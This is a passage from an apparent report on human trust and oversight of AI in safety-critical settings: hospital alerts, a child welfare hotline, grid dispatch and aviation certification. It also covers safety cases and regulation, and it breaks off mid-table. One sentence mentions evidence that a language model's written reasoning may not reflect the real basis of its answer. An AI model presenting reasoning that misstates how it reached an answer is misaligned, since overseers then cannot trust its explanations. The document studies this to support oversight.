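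The new rule should give a clearer count of failures, but it leaves out the takeovers that would matter most for early warning. A driver who takes over because the car has been hesitating at junctions may be reacting to a fault that nobody has yet identified. Researchers cannot tell from the public totals whether such takeovers used to rise before engineers recognised a fault. To find out, they would need the date engineers identified each fault and a record of drivers' takeovers before it.

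### Clinical alerts

The evidence from hospitals is better, although most of it concerns alerts based on hand-written rules rather than AI. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) reconstructed four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and estimated the numbers of missing and extra alerts.

| Alert | Cause of the fault | Effect | How it came to light |
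|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed | 9,774 missing alerts over more than three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody apparently added two conditions by mistake | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | Researchers studied graphs after it had ended |
| Many alerts at once | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts within days | Users reported it immediately |
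| Blood-thinning drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

Users noticed the extra alerts, including a suggestion to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but did not reveal the missing ones. Their reports about the blood-thinning drugs came several weeks before the technical teams had found and fixed the cause. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, 24 of whom had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from performance reports. The sample was not representative, but the results support the idea that users often notice faults that do not appear in the statistics.

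Clinicians' explicit complaints have revealed faults in alert rules. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, looked for faults using the comments that clinicians typed when they overrode an alert. The project began when a student researcher happened to notice how angry some of the comments were. Of 120 rules with at least ten comments, 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. One rule warned of missing potassium results for patients on the heart drug digoxin, but clinicians commented that the results were there. The rule had misread text such as "hemolyzed" in the results field, and after the repair its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

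Ranking the rules by how often an alert drew a comment identified faulty rules no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), while ranking them by the share of comments with frustrated wording did better (0.72). A control chart might still work, because it compares a rule with its own past instead of with other rules. But these results suggest that a grid operator should read what dispatchers write as well as count their overrides.

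The comments contained useful evidence before anyone reviewed them systematically, but it is unclear how often they came before anyone recognised the fault. The hospital had already repaired at least one of the rules. Aaron and colleagues also counted a rule as broken after a single wrong alert, so some of the 62 faults may have been minor.

Nurses complained about Epic's sepsis alarm a year before a study found that it performed poorly in Michigan, but their complaints were about the number of alerts during the pandemic, not the patients the alarm missed.

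### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) comes closest to testing the claim on a learned system. Workers at a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a model trained on past cases gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag. Some of the scores were wrong because of a technical fault.

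Workers followed 66% of all flags, but only 57% of those that the model would not have raised with correct inputs. Their behaviour therefore contained information about the fault. They could still hear the call and look up the family's records, neither of which depended on the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that following a score is not the same as trusting it.

The pattern became visible only in retrospect, and a control chart would probably not have revealed it in time. If workers override 33% of correct flags and 43% of wrong ones, and one flag in five is wrong, the overall override rate rises only from 33% to 35%. That difference would reach three standard deviations only after about 5,000 flags. The study covered about 11,800 reports over three years, and the model flagged only those with the highest risk. If the fault was there from the start, the chart would also have had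 no normal period for comparison.

### Aviation, rail and grid control

Operators' logs in these fields could provide similar evidence, but no published study seems to compare when operators first complained about or overrode an AI component with when someone recognised a fault in it. It is therefore unknown whether complaints or overrides come first. Incident reports are a weaker source than routine logs because people usually write them after something has gone wrong. Routine logs that include uneventful overrides could show a change before the first incident.

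### Why the warning may not come

Complacent operators do not notice faults, so their trust stays high while performance falls. Even an attentive doctor may not notice that an alert has failed to appear, as with the missing lead tests. A steady override rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is sound.

Trust can also fall after the failure. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. The fall can still give the organisation an early warning, because users may see several minor errors before a serious one. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, users often knew about malfunctions that safety managers and developers were unaware of. But if the first visible error is a blackout, the fall in trust comes too late to serve as a warning.

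False alarms and badly timed alerts lower trust even in systems whose logic works. At the Mayo Clinic, staff overrode eight of the most common alerts between 86% and 99% of the time, often because an alert came at the wrong point in their work or existed to satisfy a regulation. *Why do users override alerts?* reports that users do not accept about 90% of clinical alerts. At that rate, a control chart has little room to show a rise. In a batch of 200 alerts, overrides would have to increase from 180 to 193 to pass the three-standard-deviation limit, and by then users would be accepting seven alerts instead of 20.

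Override records also depend on incentives. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a less cautious one with the same software. A hotline worker may follow a flag they doubt to avoid asking a supervisor for approval to override it. Requiring a reason for each override does not guarantee an informative one. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts in two Saudi Arabian hospitals*, staff selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the typed explanations were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

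### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies tracked operators' trust from before a known fault began until someone recognised it, with a comparison group whose system remained fault-free. Researchers could run such a test in a simulator. AI4REALNET already has the necessary tools, but its CORDIS report for the year to September 2025 does not describe such an experiment.

In such a test, experienced dispatchers would work with the grid assistant for several weeks. The researchers would introduce a gradual fault for a randomly chosen half of the crews, without telling the dispatchers when. They would log overrides and checks, ask for a short trust rating after each shift, and monitor the assistant's success rate as a real operator would. They would then calculate the lead time, which is the date of the alarm based on the success rate minus the date of the alarm based on overrides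 or trust. Both alarm rules would need the same false alarm rate, set beforehand, because otherwise the more sensitive rule could give an earlier alarm simply by raising more alarms.

The faults should include missing suggestions as well as wrong ones, and some faults should be ones that dispatchers cannot detect from their other instruments. The study would also need many crews, because thousands of decisions by a few people are not independent. If overrides gave the first alarm in 28 of 40 crews with a faulty assistant, the true share could still be from about 55% to 82%.

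Hospitals could test this more cheaply on old records. For each malfunction with a known start date, they would calculate the override rate for every week before someone recognised the fault. They would then apply the same alarm rule to alerts that worked properly throughout.

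## What shapes operators' trust, and how should design respond?

To correct overtrust or undertrust, a designer has to know what changes an operator's trust. That trust depends only partly on how well the system works.

### Person, situation and system

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines. Zhang et al., who used the model to study trust in self-driving vehicles, list culture, age and gender among its influences. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the workload, the risk and how confident the operator feels that day. Learned trust comes from the system's reputation before first use and its performance afterwards.

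A designer can do little about the first layer. Some people start with the machine heuristic, a general belief that machines are safer and more trustworthy than humans. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* adds that people who feel able to handle automation trust it more, while familiarity with a system helps people judge its competence accurately. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes that trust can rise at first and then fall as people gain experience.

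### How strong are the factors?

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies and report them as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, and as differences between experimental groups, measured in standard deviations (d or g). Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled 10 correlational and 11 experimental studies of robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the work to automation in general. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of a single factor, the explainability of AI systems.

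| Subject | Factor | r | d or g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots (2011) | Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| | Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| | Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| | Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| | All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Automation (2016) | Person | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| | Automation | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | All factors | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| AI (2025) | Explainability | 0.20 | – |

Of the factors with reasonable support, the robot's performance is most strongly related to trust. In only two experiments, the effect was d = 0.71, which means that the average person who saw the better robot trusted it more than about 76% of those who saw the worse one trusted theirs. Even a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the differences in trust.

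The effect of the person on trust is uncertain, and the near-zero average for robots doesn't show that it is weak. That average, −0.02, combines two experiments with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. If it weights studies by size, the second experiment had only about seven of the 202 participants, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. For automation, personal factors had almost as large an effect in experiments as the machine did. The effect of the environment is also uncertain, because the 2016 analysis found too few studies to calculate it.

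On average, explainability has a weak effect on trust, and the results vary a great deal between studies. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Most of the studies they reviewed measured trust with questionnaires, so the result is also weak evidence about whether people rely on explained advice at the right moments.

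*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The AI's reliability was a predictor, but so was its human-likeness, which can be unrelated to performance. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) found that human-like features affected trust more when the AI acted as a servant than when it worked as a partner. The newest analysis, a conference poster on acceptance by Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), covers 40 studies. It found that people who expect an AI to be useful accept it more because they come to trust it and think better of it.

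### Complacency

Good performance raises trust, but it also gives people less reason to check. When people check a usually reliable system too little, this is called automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic monitor watched for malfunctions. The monitor caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant monitor were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When people had no other tasks, they noticed missed malfunctions efficiently, regardless of the monitor's reliability.

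Complacency therefore depends largely on how people with several tasks divide their attention, and it is sometimes reasonable. If the grid assistant is wrong once in 1,000 suggestions and each check takes a minute, a dispatcher spends almost 17 hours checking for every mistake she finds, and she has other work to do. Designers can reduce that time by making checks quicker and directing them at the situations in which the assistant tends to fail, whereas telling her to be vigilant will not reduce it.

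Training can also help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Dispatchers should therefore practise with failures of the assistant, both wrong suggestions and missing ones. The experiment was small and can't show how long the effect would last in a control room where the next real failure may be months away. Trainers also have to tell dispatchers how rare failures are in use, or the training will make them trust the assistant too little.

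### A robot that had already lost its way

*Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes a well-documented pattern called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes prefer human judgement even if the algorithm is better on average.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that people followed a robot in a simulated emergency even after seeing it perform badly. The robot first guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled there before continuing. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit, and all 26 participants followed its directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a small follow-up,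 the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not use the exit they knew.

All 26 participants followed the robot, so the formula for failure-free trials gives 95% confidence that fewer than 11% of similar people would have ignored it. The participants were not trained operators, though, and some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. They may also have believed that a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room could still know the emergency exits.

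A system should show its uncertainty instead of leaving users to infer it from past mistakes. A robot that has just lost its way could stop giving directions. The grid assistant could mark a suggestion as doubtful when a line is out and the assistant was trained on few similar cases.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust from case to case, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. For example, suppose the assistant is right in 60% of the cases it marks as doubtful, and the dispatcher alone would be right in 50% of them. She is right to be wary, but she would make things worse by replacing the assistant's suggestions with her own. Showing uncertainty improves the result only if somebody has better information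 or time to get it. The model must also be calibrated, because displaying high confidence in a wrong answer does more harm than displaying no confidence level.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation should help an operator see when the AI is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law school admission test. They had advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, getting 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words that had influenced the answer most.

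The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can sound as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one. Atf and Lewis cite a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. They also cite evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out may not be the real basis for its answer.

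Bad explanations can also cause undertrust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that people may underestimate a system's accuracy if they don't find its explanations meaningful enough. Developers seldom find out which effect their explanations have. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) cite reviews that found that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies involved users.

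An AI system should explain its suggestions only where the explanation makes them quicker to check. When an assistant suggests opening a breaker, "Line 14 falls from 108% to 91% of its limit, and line 9 rises to 88%" gives the dispatcher numbers that she can compare with a load-flow simulation. "High wind in the north" may be the true reason for the suggestion, but it gives her nothing to verify. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with mazes in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to verify. In many tasks, explanations do not make checking easier. A nurse, for example, cannot confirm a prediction of sepsis from a list of the vital signs that raised the score, because the same signs fit other illnesses.

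### Deciding before seeing the advice

Overreliance may persist because people don't think about the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three interfaces designed to make them think. The first asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's, the second showed the advice only on request, and the third made people wait for it. The 199 participants looked at meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI was right three times out of four.

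As a group, the three interfaces reduced overreliance compared with simply showing advice and an explanation, but they did not eliminate it. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the safer one. On average, the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

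The main comparison grouped the three interfaces, so it supports interrupting automatic acceptance in general more strongly than it supports asking for a first judgement. The participants also didn't face the kind of deadline a dispatcher has when a line is overloaded. A control room could ask dispatchers for a first judgement but limit these requests to cases where there is time and a wrong action could do serious harm. Making these judgements would also keep dispatchers in practice.

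Rail operators are exploring a similar idea. Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant for rescheduling trains that can either propose alternatives or check a plan the human operator has suggested. When the assistant only checks plans, the operator always decides first, without an extra step that feels like a test. But the assistant has less chance to contribute a solution the operator would not have thought of.

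### Advice that resembles the operator's own solution

Experts may also reject advice because they would have solved the problem differently. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) asked 16 air traffic controllers to resolve simulated conflicts between aircraft. The controllers later saw disguised versions of the same traffic, along with advice they believed came from a computer. Some of this advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's different one.

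Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. This fits with *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, which reports that people trust an agent more when its work style and values resemble theirs. Yet the controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. Some evidently changed their minds from one day to the next, or were wary of anything that came from a computer, so operators would not always accept even an exact copy of their own strategy.

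If several solutions are equally safe, an assistant can reasonably offer the one its user prefers, because she can understand and check it faster. But it then also tends to miss the problems she misses. Suppose a controller overlooks a conflict in 5% of difficult situations. If the assistant errs equally often but independently, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of those situations. If it makes the same errors she does, both will be wrong in 5%. Designers should therefore match the operator's strategy for routine advice and offer a different one during planning or when a mistake would be especially serious.

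### Evidence from control rooms

Only one of the experiments above tested professional operators, who were air traffic controllers working in a simulation. Results from real operations would be more convincing, but few from 2025 and 2026 have been published. In September 2025, Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of grid, rail and air traffic operators, wrote that real-world examples of people and AI learning from each other "remain limited". The use of GridOptions in a control room does not by itself show how the tool affected dispatchers' reliance. AI4REALNET's report for the year to September 2025 contains no trial results.

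One of Mussi and colleagues' scenarios concerns air traffic supervisors, who decide when to split a region of airspace between more controllers and have no integrated tool to support this decision. An AI system could recommend a split or carry it out automatically, and these two versions could need different trials even if they used the same model. For the first, researchers would count how often supervisors accept bad recommendations. For the second, they would measure how quickly supervisors notice and reverse a bad split.

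### What aviation professionals think

EASA surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports 231 valid responses to the survey, which closed in January 2024. The average score was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is the mean of three ratings, for comfort (4.58), acceptance (4.34) and trust (4.28), though Airport Industry-News presents it as the score for acceptance.

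Respondents gave their lowest rating to a scenario in which AI takes over the work of air traffic controllers, who then lose their skills. Comfort with this scenario averaged 3.62, and respondents were convinced that they could not recover the situation by hand if the technology failed. They also doubted an AI that monitors a pilot's body for signs of high workload, where trust averaged 3.86. They gave their highest rating to a scenario in which AI allocates airport terminals to airlines, which has no direct connection with safety.

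According to the report's summary, two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the detailed count is 171 of 231, or 74%. This figure overstates how hostile respondents were, because each had eight chances to reject a scenario. If each respondent had a 15% chance of rejecting any given scenario, independently of the other scenarios, about the same share would have rejected at least one.

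The survey recruited respondents through EASA's AI community and online channels, and 76% worked directly with AI, so they do not represent all pilots, controllers and mechanics. They also rated stories rather than systems they had used. Their answers therefore mostly reflect dispositional trust, the first of Hoff and Bashir's layers, and some effects of reputation, but not trust learned through use. For designers, the most useful result may be the concern about losing skills. An assistant that leaves some decisions to operators addresses this concern more directly than a friendlier display does.

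### Can design manufacture trust?

Designers who know what raises trust can raise it in a system that does not deserve it. For example, a vendor could give a mediocre grid assistant a warm voice, a human name and fluent explanations, and dispatchers would probably accept more of its suggestions. The abstract of *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* says that designers will be able to elicit higher or lower trust "as they require". Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information so that they can decide for themselves.

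The usual reply is that design should aim for calibrated trust rather than high trust, but this is a good answer only if somebody measures the difference. The table compares three invented designs on 100 disagreements between the assistant and the dispatcher. The assistant is again right in 60 of them and the dispatcher in 40.

| Design | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | All advice adopted | Correct final decisions |
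|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present display | 42 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 66 | 58 |
| With a friendly voice | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 76 | 60 |
| With uncertainty shown | 45 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 61 | 69 |

A vendor that tracks acceptance would choose the voice. The voice adds two correct decisions, because the assistant is right more often than not and any push towards accepting its advice helps slightly. But it also lets through four more wrong suggestions, one of which could cause a blackout. Displaying uncertainty lowers total acceptance but gives the best decisions. A design that earns trust makes people more willing to accept right advice than wrong advice, whereas manufactured trust makes them more willing to accept both.

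Deliberately raising trust can still be legitimate. If nurses ignore a much improved sepsis alarm because they remember the old one, the hospital should tell them what has changed and show them the new results from their own wards. The hospital needs honest figures, preferably from someone other than the vendor, and must update them when the alarm's performance changes.

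## How is the evidence judged and certified?

A vendor may give a grid operator thousands of test results, several proofs and a report on simulated attacks. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence shows that the assistant is safe enough to use. In aviation, a public authority decides. Under the EU's rules for AI in power grids, the vendor judges its own system. Elsewhere, buyers often rely on certificates that the vendor has paid for.

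### A safety case for the grid assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors begin with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until each can rest on a piece of evidence. A small safety case for the grid assistant, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- **Top claim:** The assistant causes at most about one harmful switching action in 10,000 requests.
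  - **Claim 1:** With correct readings, the AI component proposes a harmful action in at most one request in 100.
    - *Evidence:* 299 simulated requests, drawn from the operational profile, without a harmful proposal.
  - **Claim 2:** With correct readings, the load-flow check misses at most one harmful proposal in 100.
    - *Evidence:* 299 harmful proposals from a search for failures, all of which the check blocked.
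  - **Claim 3:** A wrong reading does not mislead both the AI component and the check.
    - *Evidence:* the check gets its breaker positions from separate sensors; tests with falsified readings.
  - **Claim 4:** The assistant makes no suggestions outside its ODD.
    - *Evidence:* tests of the runtime monitor at the limits of the ODD.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims. Here it is mostly multiplication (0.01 × 0.01 is one in 10,000). Each of the two tests gives 95% confidence, so together they give at least 90%. The case leaves out any benefit from the dispatcher, who might catch some of the remaining errors but might also have stopped checking.

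Writing the argument down shows that it is weakest at claim 3. Suppose that in one request in 1,000, a wrong breaker position leads the AI component to propose a harmful action and the check to approve it. The assistant would then cause about 11 harmful actions in 10,000 requests, even though claims 1 and 2 would still be true. The evidence for claim 3 is mostly a description of the design rather than a count of failures, so a reviewer should examine that evidence first.

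### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It covers the AI component and assumes that engineers assess the rest of the system separately. Developers go through six stages, and in each they fill in a template for that part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What it could involve for the grid assistant |
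|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take over a safety requirement from the whole system, such as "no suggestion may overload a line" |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn it into measurable limits on performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | State what the data must cover, and set some aside that the developers never see |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, and record why the developers chose this design |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on the data set aside, or prove properties of it |
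| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the whole system, and log its errors in use |

The York researchers were thinking mainly of supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer. The grid agent learned from rewards in a simulator, so its developers would have to extend stage 3 to cover the simulator and the reward formula.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car. It requires a safety case but sets no pass marks. Much of the text lists topics the case has to address and common mistakes in writing one, so an author who has never thought about flooded roads has to deal with them or explain why they don't matter. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the product is in use that can show a claim is false. For claim 3 above, an indicator could be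 the number of requests in which the two sources give different breaker positions.

### Authors who look for support

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

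Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this, because people who set out to show that a system is safe notice the evidence for it and overlook the rest. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. The problem is probably worse with AI components, because a developer with many test sets can usually find one on which the network does well.

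One remedy is independent review, which UL 4600 requires. The reviewer needs access to the system as well as the safety case, because they can't tell from the document alone which tests were left out. Some reviewers are also more independent than others. A reviewer paid by the vendor may hope for another contract, and an engineer from another department still works for the company that wrote the safety case.

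Another remedy is to write doubts into the safety case. Safety researchers call them defeaters, and there are three places to aim them. For claim 1 they could be:

- **At the claim:** "In the March trial, the component did propose a harmful action twice in 100 requests."
- **At the evidence:** "The simulator misses 15% of real overloads."
- **At the step from evidence to claim:** "All 299 requests came from summer, but the claim also covers winter."

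The authors must then answer each doubt or record it as a risk that somebody has accepted. This works only if the doubts are serious. Authors who choose their own doubts will tend to pick ones they can answer, so it is better to have outsiders write them.

Leveson's criticism is convincing as an account of how people write safety cases, but it is a weaker reason to do without them. A developer without a safety case makes the same assumptions but doesn't write them down, so critics have less to challenge.

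### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most developed method for judging a learned component. Much of it goes back to two joint studies by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined a neural network that uses camera images to guide landings. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined a network that detects other aircraft. Daedalean hoped to sell such systems, so a likely applicant for approval helped design the examination, although a disclaimer rules out any expectation that approval would be granted.

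The studies helped develop the idea of learning assurance. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, covers the planned actions used to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also meet its requirements, work on new data and withstand disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. Learning adds a second V, which makes a W. For a collision avoidance network, the steps would be:

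1. Derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system.
2. Collect and label the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, choose the measures of success, the candidate designs and the training software.
4. Train the candidates and use the validation set to select one.
5. Evaluate that one network on the test set, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
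6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check running time, memory and accuracy again on that computer.
8. Have somebody independent confirm that the data met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.
9. Verify the whole system against its requirements.

Step 7 is necessary because the converted network may round numbers differently from the one that passed step 5. Step 8 partly replaces the trace links an auditor follows in conventional software. An auditor can't link a requirement to a weight, but can link it to the data and training run that produced a particular version of the network.

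One of EASA's objectives requires applicants to state quantified bounds on how much worse a network may perform on new data. Current methods cannot reliably provide such bounds, and in the MLEAP project the bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. The developer of a small collision avoidance network may be able to meet the objective, while the developer of a large camera network would have to rely more on tests.

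These objectives appear in EASA's concept paper. Issue 02 of the paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is by its own description neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA can still make the objectives binding for a particular applicant. Its 2022 special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA (2026) mentions no approvals in an overview it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026.

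### The aviation rules at the end of 2026

EASA sorts AI by the role left to people. Level 0 covers automated processing of information that has no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act by themselves under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention.

The EU AI Act applies to most aviation products only indirectly, by amending the law on which EASA's rules are based. EASA therefore proposed its own specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reprints the agency's plan for a second proposal in 2026, which would write the general specifications into the rules for each field. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described the second proposal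 as forthcoming.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would turn learning assurance into a procedure that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic could accept, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was due in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave 31 December 2026 as the target.

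| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still due in September |
| Second proposal | Rules for individual fields of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
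| ED-324/ARP6983, first edition | Supervised learning without changes in use | Draft in late October 2026 |

EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper under its current roadmap. It is the first of these papers to cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the grid agent. The joint standard defers reinforcement learning to a later edition and also excludes information security and human factors.

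The more important limit is that the first edition of the standard doesn't cover the two most critical assurance levels, A and B. Aviation assigns components to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. If the safety assessment puts a collision avoidance network at level A or B, its developer can't use the standard.

This caution looks reasonable given the formula for failure-free trials. For large aeroplanes, regulators tolerate failures with "major" effects (level C) about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with 100 units running continuously. The limit for the next category, "hazardous", is 100 times stricter, and the same 100 units would need 34 years. These limits apply to whole functions rather than to software, but they show how quickly testing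 becomes impractical, and the case then depends on confidence in the development process.

Confidence in a process should come from a record of good results, and learning assurance has almost no such record yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers work and not enough on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the network's properties, including its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour outside the ODD.

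The FAA has tried this on a low-risk function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The company and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would be enough. The case is a useful precedent for level D but offers little guidance for functions on which lives depend. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research from 2021 to 2024, still notes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

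### Functional safety standards in other industries

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, as when a relay disconnects an overloaded line. The general standard for it, IEC 61508, predates modern neural networks. It mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and does not recommend that use at the top three of its four safety levels.

The 2024 ISO/IEC report TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing functional safety standards. They need additional methods for the second, and no known method is sufficient yet for the third. A small collision avoidance network whose properties a verifier can prove is closer to the first class than a large language model is. TR 5469 sets no requirements, so a product cannot conform to it. Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024.

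Many engineers avoid the problem by keeping the safety function out of the AI component. For the grid assistant, they would assign the safety function to the load-flow check and certify the check as conventional software. The check must then be good enough by itself. If the safety case takes no credit for the AI component, engineers have to assume that every proposal could be harmful, and the check may miss only one in 10,000. Testing this would take about 30,000 harmful proposals instead of 299.

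EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool needs approval if people rely on its output without a full, independent check, but may not need it otherwise.

### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI, including as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

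It is unclear whether the grid assistant is a safety component. The definition adopted in 2024 includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which fits an assistant that could cause a blackout. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water pressure monitoring. A monitor that blocks overloads would fit both descriptions, but an assistant that mainly saves the cost of changing power station output fits only the 2024 definition. A cautious vendor would still treat that assistant as high-risk.

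High-risk systems have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping, among others. Those closest to the measurements in the earlier sections are in Articles 14 and 15:

| Requirement | What the Act asks for | Possible evidence for the grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
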